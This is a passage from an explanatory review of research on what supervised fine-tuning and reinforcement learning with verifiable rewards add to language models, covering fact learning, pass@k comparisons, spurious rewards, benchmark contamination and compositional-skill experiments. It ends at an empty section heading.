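As accuracy fell, the model's attention layers also gave less weight to the person's name when the model began its answer. Holding the outputs of these layers close to their earlier values reduced the harm. Kaplan and colleagues' model forgot just as much when they trained only the feed-forward networks, whose outputs feed into the attention layers above, so forgetting doesn't require a change in the attention layers' own parameters.

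Dang and colleagues also undid much of the damage by training a model on unknown facts first and known facts last. The known facts made up 20% of the data. This model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts, and more accurate than one that saw the same examples in random order. Accuracy recovered even for attributes the final examples did not cover. So the model had probably kept many of the facts it appeared to have lost, but become worse at retrieving them.

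### Keeping new facts out of the training data

If SFT is meant to change how a model answers, developers can avoid much of this trouble by removing facts the model doesn't know from the training data. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, did this for 3,468 ordinary prompts and responses from Open Assistant, a volunteer-written collection. GPT-5-mini broke each response into claims and wrote five questions about each factual claim. Qwen3-4B-Base answered every question twice. The researchers counted a claim as known if at least two of the five questions drew an answer that supported it and no more than two drew an answer that contradicted it. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the response without the unknown claims, or turned it into a refusal if too little remained. About 79% of the factual claims were kept.

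After ordinary SFT, Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the claims in the model's biographies of 500 people. Training on the rewritten data raised this to 56.2%, but the model declined to write 252 of the biographies, up from 4, and the total number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. On a broader set of topics, the supported share rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, with 55 refusals out of 500. An earlier method, training the model on its own responses, brought no improvement, probably because those responses included its mistakes.

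To test whether unknown claims were to blame, Becker and colleagues varied their share while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data the same. These are the results for biographies:

| Known share of factual claims in training | Claims with support | Number of supported claims | Refusals out of 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
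| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

Each training set contained 302 refusals, but the model learned to refuse often only when all the factual claims in the other responses were known. It may have needed that contrast to connect refusing with not knowing. Much of the improvement is therefore a change of disposition, and Becker and colleagues themselves describe it as a more conservative way of responding. The model did not learn more about the people. (The training responses also differed somewhat in length, because the base model knew most of the claims and few remained when the researchers kept only the unknown ones.)

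### Facts that a model has stored but cannot use

A model can store a fact in a form that it cannot use to answer questions. The test used so far, whether the base model can answer a question about a fact, would miss such facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this by pretraining small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences giving the person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people and tested them on questions about the other half. The models had seen everyone's biography during pretraining, so they only had to learn how to retrieve the answers.

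A model pretrained on one biography per person, with the sentences always in the same order, learned to predict the biographical details almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, it answered nearly all the training questions correctly but only 9.7% of the test questions. Larger models, more pretraining and different fine-tuning settings did not solve the problem. When pretraining included five biographies of each person, with different wording and the sentences in different orders, test accuracy rose to 96.6%. Five wordings with the sentences in a fixed order gave 41%, and one wording with the sentences in five different orders gave 70%.

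Allen-Zhu and Li found the reason with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal vectors. In the model that had seen one biography per person, a probe placed just after the name identified the employer only about 2% of the time, while a probe placed just before the employer was almost always right. The model had linked the employer to the whole preceding passage, roughly as "the person born on this date who went to this university works at Meta". A question supplies only the name, which was not enough for the model to retrieve the employer. In a model pretrained on varied biographies, a probe placed just after the name was right nearly 100% of the time.

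Fine-tuning therefore cannot always elicit what a model has memorised. The model might still produce the employer if it were given the opening of the biography and allowed to recite the rest, so access to the fact depends on the prompt. This also complicates the sorting by Gekhman and colleagues, because a fact classed as Unknown may be in the weights even if a direct question doesn't elicit it.

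Training a model on varied biographies of some people also improved its answers about others. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, accuracy on questions about people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books had no such effect. Mixing questions and answers about half the people into pretraining also worked, giving 86.6% accuracy on questions about the other half, who had only one biography each. Developers can thus make facts easier to retrieve before post-training begins, and Allen-Zhu and Li argue that fine-tuning is often too late to do this.

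### Adding facts by continued pretraining

Continued pretraining is further next-token prediction on new documents after the main pretraining. Dang and colleagues used it to teach their model about the 2,000 invented people before fine-tuning. They wrote 50 versions of each biography for the people in the training questions, and between 5 and 50 for the people in the test. That comes to roughly 77,500 short biographies for 8,000 facts, or nearly 40 sentences per fact. Kaplan and colleagues taught the same number of facts with one question and answer per fact, repeated over many epochs.

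The extra text lets the model use the facts to answer questions it has not practised. Dang and colleagues tested their model on people whose details it had seen only in biographies, and Allen-Zhu and Li's single-biography models failed in the same situation. Kaplan and colleagues report success rates for new facts only on the training questions themselves, so their model may have learned little more than which answer goes with which question. Models already pretrained on a lot of text still seem to need varied text to learn new facts. Allen-Zhu and Li note that Jiang and colleagues later confirmed their results with a pretrained Llama-7B.

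Becker and colleagues, citing earlier work, consider continued pretraining better suited than SFT to adding knowledge. That is plausible, but continued pretraining may also damage existing knowledge. This is because the interference that Kaplan and colleagues describe depends on how similar the new names are to old ones, not on the format of the training text. A fair comparison would teach the same facts by both methods, ask about them in new ways, and count the old facts lost with each method. None of these studies makes this comparison in its main experiments.

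Still, models can clearly learn facts late in training. Plain SFT taught a model about 95% of 8,000 facts that the base model had never produced in testing, but lowered its accuracy on facts it had known well by 11 to 15 points. Self-distillation reduced that loss to 2 or 3 points. For facts that a model must use in many kinds of question, the evidence better supports continued pretraining on varied rewordings, followed by SFT on how to answer. Short SFT runs add few facts, so Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis describes the usual result of alignment fairly well, but it is not a limit on what later training can add.

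## Comparing sampled answers before and after reinforcement learning

A model usually gives a fact it has learned every time someone asks, but it may fail a hard mathematics problem nine times and solve it on the tenth. Studies of what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) adds therefore sample many answers to each problem from both the base model and the trained one. They then check whether the base model could already solve the problems that the trained model solves.

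### How pass@k works

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. With four answers, one of them correct, and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs miss the correct answer, so the estimate is 0.5. Using c/n in place of p in the first formula would give 0.44. That shortcut comes out too low on average, whereas the counting formula is unbiased. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

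Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts, and reinforcement learning then raises its success rate on the first to 60% and lowers its success rate on the second to 0.01%.

| | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@1024 before | pass@1024 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First problem | 1% | 60% | 99.997% | 100% |
| Second problem | 1% | 0.01% | 99.997% | 9.7% |
| Average | 1% | 30% | 99.997% | 55% |

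Losing the second problem barely lowers pass@1, and the gain on the first barely raises pass@1024. On a graph of pass@k against k, the trained model's curve starts far above the base model's and ends far below it.

### The crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing in many real models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Llama-3.1-8B, with versions that another group had trained by GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems, without SFT first. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to AIME24, which has 30 problems from a 2024 competition. Both versions of each model got the same prompt, without examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

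The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two other trained models, including one by Liu and colleagues, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME24 but fell behind as k increased. The curves were similar for code and for problems with images, although the starting models there had already been instruction-tuned.

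The trained models solved almost no problems that the starting models had not also solved. On AIME24, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 consecutive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning and often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. The first half of that has better support than the second. In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad mathematics, and tested it on those problems, on 821 others from the same collection, and on MATH500. These are the percentages solved:

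| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out, pass@1 | Held-out, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

By step 150, held-out pass@1 had risen by 15 points and pass@256 had fallen by 0.8 points, or about seven problems. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms had held-out pass@256 scores between 67.0% and 69.7%, three of them slightly above the base model. On MATH500, all six algorithms ended slightly above the base model. So this amount of training had little effect on how many problems the model could solve within 256 attempts.

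The clear loss came later, with held-out pass@256 down 5.2 points by step 450. By then the model, training on 128 problems per step, had gone through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times, and most of its further progress was on those problems. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from training on a small set of problems for too long.

Yue and colleagues also tested possible reasons why the trained model falls behind the base model at large k. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's helped a little but didn't close the gap. Drawing 32 answers per problem in training instead of 8 also helped somewhat. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse, which is odd because the penalty is supposed to keep the trained model close to the base model.

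### Did the base model really find the solutions?

To check whether the trained model's solutions were already within the base model's reach, Yue and colleagues measured their perplexity. For a response of T tokens, this is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token | question and earlier tokens)),

which is low when the model finds the text easy to predict. They took two AIME24 problems and sampled 16 responses to each from both models. The base model gave the trained model's responses low perplexity, in the same range as the more predictable of its own.

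Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity can be low even when a response depends on an inspired step that the base model would almost never take. If a 1,000-token response contains one such step, to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million, that step raises the perplexity by only 1.4%.

Reading the solutions gives better evidence than checking only the final answers, because a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, they first removed problems that a model could get right without any reasoning, which left 18. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six hard problems they could judge, and the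 trained model for four of six.

Judging whether a solution is valid can be difficult. The first base-model solution that Yue and colleagues print is to a problem about how many of 900 residents own all four of a set of objects. The model sets up the right equation at once, but gets the arithmetic wrong and arrives at a negative number. On its third try, it returns to the same equation, adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 (the sum is 2,024), and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 (the sum is 905). The two errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is correct. Whether this counts as solving the problem is a matter of judgment, because the method is sound but a reader who checked each line would reject the solution.

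### The contrast with distillation

Yue and colleagues also tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long reasoning texts written by R1, its much larger reasoning model. The distilled model beat the base model at every k they tested. They conclude that distillation, unlike RLVR as developers currently practise it, can teach a model new ways of reasoning.

This fits the theory, in which SFT isn't limited to solutions the base model samples. But the comparison between the two algorithms is unequal, because R1's texts carry far more information than a mark of right or wrong, and they came from a model that had itself been through large-scale reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues don't claim the limit is permanent. They suggest trying to overcome it with longer training, better exploration and tasks that give the model feedback over several turns.

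Small tests in 2026 found similar declines, but they are weak statistical evidence. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports an experiment that cost about three dollars, in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points after reinforcement learning (RL) and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. It says that RL "sharpens" and calls the result decisive, but a drop of 3.4 points is about one problem in thirty. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) is more cautious about its results. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, one fine-tuned model's pass@8 fell from 46.1% to 39.3% over 20 steps of RL, while a version with extra mid-training stayed at 45% to 46%. The drop is six tasks out of 89, in a single run.

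### Training for longer, and starting earlier

Several groups have since reported reinforcement learning that does extend what a model can solve. The ProRL study by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained for longer and on more varied tasks, and found problems that the trained model solved and the base model never did. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite it as evidence that long and carefully controlled training can move the boundary. Yue and colleagues saw the reverse as training went on, so length can't be the whole explanation. The variety of the tasks may matter more, given how often their model repeated the same 2,000 problems. (And "never" always means never within the number of samples drawn.)

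Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, varied how much pretraining a model had received before further training. They pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies along the way. From each copy they made one model by reinforcement learning alone, one by SFT on a worked solution to each problem, and one by SFT followed by reinforcement learning on the same problems.

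After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised GSM8K pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@8 and pass@32 rose too. From 10 billion tokens on, it matched the usual sequence of SFT and then reinforcement learning on pass@1, although the model never saw a worked solution. In the usual sequence, SFT raised pass@32 a good deal and the reinforcement learning after it lowered pass@32 slightly. Bansal and colleagues infer that the sharpening others have reported comes from the SFT stage. They suggest that once a model has learned solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning has little left to discover and mainly refines what the model has already learned.

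There are two reasons to doubt so broad a conclusion. First, if a problem's success rate goes from 1% to 60%, pass@32 goes from 28% to nearly 100%. The reweighting formula predicts this kind of gain, so a rise in pass@32 isn't evidence that the model was taught something new. Yue and colleagues' curves also mostly crossed at larger k than Bansal and colleagues measured. Second, Yue and colleagues' mathematics models had no separate SFT stage either, yet their curves crossed. One way to reconcile the two results is that Qwen2.5's pretraining probably included questions with answers, as Liu and colleagues suspect, which would have had some of the same effect as SFT. This explanation is less convincing for Llama-3.1-8B, whose curves also crossed.

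The early results also depended on the random seed. With fewer than 10 billion tokens of pretraining, some runs failed, and Bansal and colleagues report the successful ones. In one failed run, the training reward looked the same as in a successful run, but pass@1 on GSM8K barely rose and pass@32 fell.

On the harder MATH problems, reinforcement learning alone did worse than SFT followed by reinforcement learning at every stage of pretraining. A model four times the size started with higher scores but did not gain more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining helped much more. This supports the view that reinforcement learning, even when it raises pass@32, depends on what pretraining has made possible.

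Enough supervised data could extend the model's range further. SFT on all the worked solutions in the dataset, about 23 per problem on average, gave higher pass@8 and pass@32 than reinforcement learning did. But SFT also lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. Bansal and colleagues also tried averaging the updates from both methods at every step. This gave the best pass@32 of any recipe with one solution per problem and kept the other scores intact, but pass@1 was lower than with either method alone.

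### Help with problems the model never solves

Cai and colleagues targeted problems on which reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce because every sampled answer is wrong. They repeated a three-step cycle three times with five models of 7 to 8 billion weights. First, they sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem to find out which problems the model solved easily, rarely or never. Next, they picked between 20 and 43 problems, some that had taken the model a little over 32 attempts and others that it had narrowly failed to solve in 256, and fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's written solutions. Finally, they ran GRPO on hard problems that the model still sometimes solved.

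Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points compared with the base models. Ordinary RLVR alone lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the five base models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, and the trained models solved 226 of these. The trained models left 350 problems unsolved, including about 38 that the base models had solved.

If the figures are right, the full method taught the models to solve problems, by the definition used here with a budget of 256 samples. The gain can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning, because the method also uses a few solutions from a teacher. Cai and colleagues compared only the base model, ordinary RLVR and the full method, so their results don't separate the effect of those solutions from the effect of the choice of problems.

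Some of the 226 problems would probably have gone from unsolved to solved without any training. If a model has a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and then a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in another 256 attempts. Sampling the base models a second time would show how many problems go from unsolved to solved by luck.

The numbers also have problems. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems out of 560, but the reported count is 86. Some base scores are strangely low. A version of Qwen3-8B distilled from R1 got 15.2% on MATH500 with one attempt, which is hard to believe of a model built for reasoning. A tight limit on response length could cause this by cutting the model off before it reached an answer. Training could then raise the score just by making the model finish sooner.

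Results for ordinary RLVR also varied widely between models around the average of −0.5. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 18.2 points of pass@256 on MATH500. Qwen3-8B gained on all three tests, by as much as 24.4 points on AIME 2025, where it did better than with the teacher's help. These gains could mean that plain reinforcement learning extended the model's range at large k, but with base scores this low, the model could equally have learned to finish its answers.

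### Lucky guesses and the choice of k

Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would be right once in a thousand attempts on average, and its pass@1024 would be 64%. Real models don't guess uniformly, but a model that narrows the answer down to a few dozen candidates will guess it well before a thousand attempts. Base models give more varied answers, so they stand to gain more from guessing than models trained with reinforcement learning.

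Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose counting an answer as correct only if the reasoning that leads to it is also correct. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, after "chain of thought", and use it to argue that RLVR does promote correct reasoning. The stricter measure can greatly widen the gap between a base model and a trained one. Suppose a base model gets a problem right in 1% of attempts but reasons correctly in only a tenth of those. Its ordinary pass@256 is 92%, but its score with the reasoning counted is 23%. A trained model that reasoned correctly in a tenth of all its attempts would score almost 100% on both measures, so its lead would grow from about 8 percentage points to about 77.

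A program then has to grade the reasoning, because nobody can read hundreds of solutions to every problem by hand. The chance that the program wrongly accepts at least one solution grows with k, just as the chance of a lucky guess does. A program that accepted one bad solution in a hundred could undo much of the benefit of checking the reasoning.

Guessing is unlikely to explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They found valid solutions to most of the hard problems they checked by hand, and the curves kept the same shape after they removed the AIME24 problems that were easy to guess. The curves for code also crossed, and a program that passes a full set of tests is very hard to write by accident. Qu recommends routinely checking a random sample of the base model's successes for sound reasoning and reporting the rate of false successes next to pass@k.

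No single value of k, the number of answers sampled per problem, is uniquely correct, and the choice can change which model looks better. The trained model often scores higher than the base model at 32 attempts but lower at 1,024.

Comparisons at large k have statistical problems. When k equals the number of samples drawn, as it does at the right-hand end of Yue and colleagues' curves, the estimate for a problem is 1 if any answer was correct and 0 if none was. One stray success therefore counts as much as a hundred, and on AIME24 it adds 3.3 points to the score. On MATH500, a base model already solves 96% of the problems in 256 attempts, so the score has almost no room to rise after training.

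### Spurious rewards

A further experiment raised doubts about pass@1 as well. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with being right. Shao and colleagues report these gains in accuracy on MATH500:

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
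| The correct answer, with a single training problem | 26.0 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance alone | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they can't have taught the model any. Yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. (The figures differ between versions of the work. Lambert, a co-author, reported gains of 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for correct ones in the Interconnects post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.) For this model and benchmark, most of the improvement from RLVR must have come from behaviour the model already had.

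The effect is largely confined to Qwen models. Shao and colleagues found that rewards which worked for Qwen often did nothing for Llama 3 or OLMo 2, and some of those models got worse. They trace the difference to pretraining, where Qwen2.5-Math learned to write solutions as Python code without running it. According to a summary of *Spurious Rewards* (2025), the model did this in 65% of its answers before reinforcement learning and in over 90% afterwards, whatever the reward. Its answers are more often right when it writes them in code. The Llama and OLMo models either didn't write code this way or did worse when they did.

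Random rewards can strengthen a habit the model already has. *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to a bias in GRPO, which probably comes from a rule called clipping. GRPO stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved by more than a set fraction within an update. If the fraction is 20%, a token with a probability of 2% can rise to 2.4% or fall to 1.6% before the limit applies. A token at 85% would reach its upper limit at 102%, which is impossible, so clipping limits only its decreases. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, so this asymmetry produces a drift towards tokens the model already prefers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise concludes that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is and provides no useful information about the task.

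The measured gain from training also depends on the starting score, which varies with the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later paper by the researchers behind the experiment, reports that a "spurious prompt" raised the same model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. Liu and colleagues had already found that changing the template could raise this model's score from 0% to 38%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that many claims about reinforcement learning, including the one from this experiment, start from base scores that are too low. They argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat putting a few examples in the same model's prompt, which requires no training. Much of the gain from random rewards may therefore have come from making up for a poor prompt.

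### Test problems in the pretraining data

Another possible explanation is contamination, the presence of test problems in the pretraining data. Benchmark questions and their official solutions are on public websites, and a model pretrained on those pages may recite an answer while appearing to reason. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to contamination. It covers three misleading rewards: one given at random half the time, one given for wrong answers instead of right ones, and one given for matching the model's most common wrong answer. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorised shortcuts. However, it counts every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of what it sets out to explain.

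*Exploration vs Exploitation* used training problems from datasets that are not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This is a sensible precaution, but it covers only the training problems. If the model has already seen the test problems, training on clean data can still make it more likely to recall their answers.

In pass@k comparisons, a contaminated benchmark exaggerates what the base model can do and leaves less for reinforcement learning to add. Suppose a base model has partly memorized a published solution and reproduces it once in 200 attempts. At k = 1,024, the problem counts as one the base model can solve. If training then makes the model recite the solution reliably, the curves look the same as if training had elicited a skill, even though the model might fail on a new problem of the same kind.

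Testing on newer problems reduces the chance that models have memorised the solutions. The 279 LiveCodeBench problems that Yue and colleagues used date from August 2024 to January 2025, so they are probably newer than most of the tested models' pretraining data. The curves crossed on these problems too, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

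## Experiments on models whose training history is known

Few developers publish their pretraining data, so outsiders often cannot tell what a model learned from it. Even a competition problem newer than the model can require a method that appears in that data thousands of times. Some researchers avoid this problem by inventing a task that exists nowhere else, or by pretraining a small model from scratch on text they have generated themselves. They then know which single steps the model has learned and which combinations it has never seen, and can check whether it can perform those combinations after further training. This approach limits them to artificial tasks and mostly small models.

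### Teaching f and g but withholding f(g(x))

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 short functions with meaningless names, each of which changes a string of letters. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, so it turns "tihess" into "tihes". Each function is a primitive skill, meaning a single step in a longer solution. A Level 1 problem applies one function, a Level 2 problem applies one function to the output of another, and so on.

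The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct individual functions. They showed it a function's code, asked it to work out the output for a given string, and kept the correct responses. Then they deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so that it had to learn to recall what a function such as func_16 does from its name alone. None of the examples applied one function to the output of another.

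The researchers then trained copies of this model by reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty. Each copy made 16 attempts per problem and was rewarded only when the final string was correct. Some copies practised pairs of functions, such as func_2(func_16(x)). These pairs used only some of the functions. The test problems used the others, which the model had learned singly but never combined.

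A copy that practised only single functions reached about 90% on Level 1 but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on anything longer. Copies that practised pairs improved from 5% to around 30% on Level 3 and from 1% to 15% on Level 4, without ever practising more than two functions at a time.

Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning (RFT) on the same pairs, which is the comparison Li and Liu recommend. In RFT, the model samples answers, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest by SFT. Even after several rounds, the RFT model got only 15% of the new pairs right and never more than 2.6% of the Level 3 problems. The copy trained by reinforcement learning on pairs alone got 64% of the new pairs and 27% of the Level 3 problems right.

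The rise from 5% to 30% could still be tail reweighting, so the results with many attempts per problem are more convincing. On Level 5, a copy trained on both single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite on real benchmarks, where base models caught up as the number of attempts grew. Yuan and colleagues also saw the gap shrink, but only on Levels 1 and 2, which the starting model could already solve. They argue that averaging over easy and hard problems in a benchmark can hide a new skill.

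Gemini-2.5-Pro sorted the responses to Level 3 problems by type of error. Over half of the starting model's responses ignored the combination, for example by working through only one function, and over a third misread how the functions fitted together. RFT and practice on single functions changed this pattern little. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model no longer ignored the combination, and most of its remaining errors were mistakes in carrying out a single function.

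These errors may also have come from the first stage of training, which gave the model over 100,000 prompts with exactly one function in each and may have taught it to expect only one. Llama had presumably seen plenty of nested code in pretraining and already knew how to combine steps, so reinforcement learning may have only removed this bad habit, which would be closer to bringing out what the model already knew than to teaching it something new. The gap at 1,024 samples counts against this explanation but does not exclude it, because a model with a strong habit can repeat the same error in a thousand samples.

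Some of what the model learned carried over to another task, Countdown, in which it has to reach a target by combining given numbers, for example 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the basic steps of both Countdown and the string task, and it solved about 17% of the three-number Countdown problems. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and adding pairs of string functions raised it to 35%. None of the models had reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model trained on pairs of string functions but not on the basic steps of Countdown failed completely.

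### When models fail to combine skills

Other experiments have been less successful. *OMEGA* reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but that the gains rarely carried over to problems that combined two skills. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training, like their own runs on single functions, gave the models no incentive to combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that practice on single skills may not be enough for combined tasks, although practice on combined tasks also improves the single skills.

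*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with these results. It used chains of calculations in which each part needed the result of the one before. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts brought large gains when SFT had included chains of two parts, but none when SFT had covered only single calculations, even though the model could do every part. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, reached a similar conclusion with program-writing tasks and models of up to 32 billion weights. SFT gave the models the ability to combine functions, and reinforcement learning preserved it without extending it to deeper combinations. A handful of SFT examples that the model could not solve by a shortcut was enough to teach this ability, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts failed to teach it.

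The difficulty of the training problems may explain part of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues trained their model on the shortest possible combinations. It must have solved some of these at the start, because it already got 5% of the three-function problems right. *Select and Improve* started reinforcement learning on chains of at least three parts. A model that had never seen a chain may not have completed any, which would have left nothing to reinforce.

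Some combinations are also much harder for models to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked which forms of arithmetic expression models mastered during reinforcement learning on Countdown. The models learned shallow, balanced forms such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deep, unbalanced ones such as a − (b × (c + d)), which nests everything on the right. They remained unreliable on forms nested to the right, even compared with other forms of the same depth. However, they succeeded on longer problems and on forms that had not appeared in training.

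### A grammar with checkable steps

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) object that Yuan and colleagues started from a Llama model, so it is unclear how much the model had already learned about combining skills in pretraining. They avoid this problem by pretraining their own small transformer using only an alphabet of 20 letters and a set of rules for rewriting them. Each rule expands a letter into a string of two to six letters. Each letter has one to three rules, and no two rules share a string. A contraction applies a rule backwards, replacing the string with its letter.

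Suppose the model receives the word "ndiq" and has to reduce it to the letter "a". Three contractions are enough:

| Word before | Rule, applied backwards | Word after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ndiq | q → nd | qiq |
| qiq | s → iq | qs |
| qs | a → qs | a |

A program generated the pretraining data by starting with random words and repeatedly applying an expansion or contraction, chosen at random from those the rules allowed. The model therefore saw many correct single steps, but no step that combined several contractions and no demonstration of how to reduce a word to a chosen letter.

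In reinforcement learning, the model received a word and a target letter and had to write out its reductions line by line in at most 256 tokens. Difficulty depended on this limit. At the lowest of the five levels, a solution with one contraction per line fit within it. At higher levels, such a solution exceeded the limit by a growing number of steps, so the model had to do more than one contraction per line. It could combine independent contractions, for example by rewriting "ndiq" directly as "qs", which Abdulsalam and colleagues call a parallel contraction. It could also collapse a sequence in which one contraction depends on another, for example by rewriting "qiq" directly as "a", which they call a macro.

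On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved no problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved some of them within 16 attempts. If a model is counted as already able to solve a problem only when it succeeds within 1,024 samples, reinforcement learning taught it something new. But these problems are hard because of the token limit. With more tokens, the pretrained model might have reached some of the answers one step at a time, so reinforcement learning may have taught it a shorter procedure rather than given it answers it couldn't otherwise reach.

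Each line is a rewrite that a program can check against the rules, so Abdulsalam and colleagues could follow how the procedure developed. The model first became more reliable at single contractions, then began to combine them into macros and parallel contractions. Later it reused the combinations that worked until it had a stable set. This order fits the earlier example of the 30-step problem, in which practice on short problems made it possible to solve a long one.

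### Why rejection fine-tuning stalls

With RFT on the same problems, the model improved quickly at first and then levelled off. It tried many kinds of step that were absent from pretraining, but most of these broke the rules. Answers with invalid steps could still earn a reward, because the checker checked only that each line began with the word that ended the previous one and that the last line ended with the target. RFT trains the model on every step of a rewarded answer, including invalid ones.

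GRPO also uses the failures. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. In a group of G answers of which n succeed, each success gets a weight of √((G − n)/n) and each failure a weight of −√(n/(G − n)). Suppose some kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Adding up the weights gives the total push towards that step, if we ignore clipping and the KL penalty:

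√(n(G − n)) × [k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)].

The sign depends on whether the step is more common among the successes or the failures. With four answers, two of them successful, an invalid step that appears in one success and both failures gets 2 × (0.5 − 1) = −1, so GRPO makes it less likely. RFT trains the model only on the successes, half of which contain the invalid step, so the model learns to reproduce it.

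Abdulsalam and colleagues also show that with unlimited samples and very small updates, RFT would push the model in the same direction as reinforcement learning, which explains why RFT does well early on. The two methods differ in practice because RFT repeatedly copies a small number of successful answers, along with whatever else is in them.

### What the pretraining had to contain

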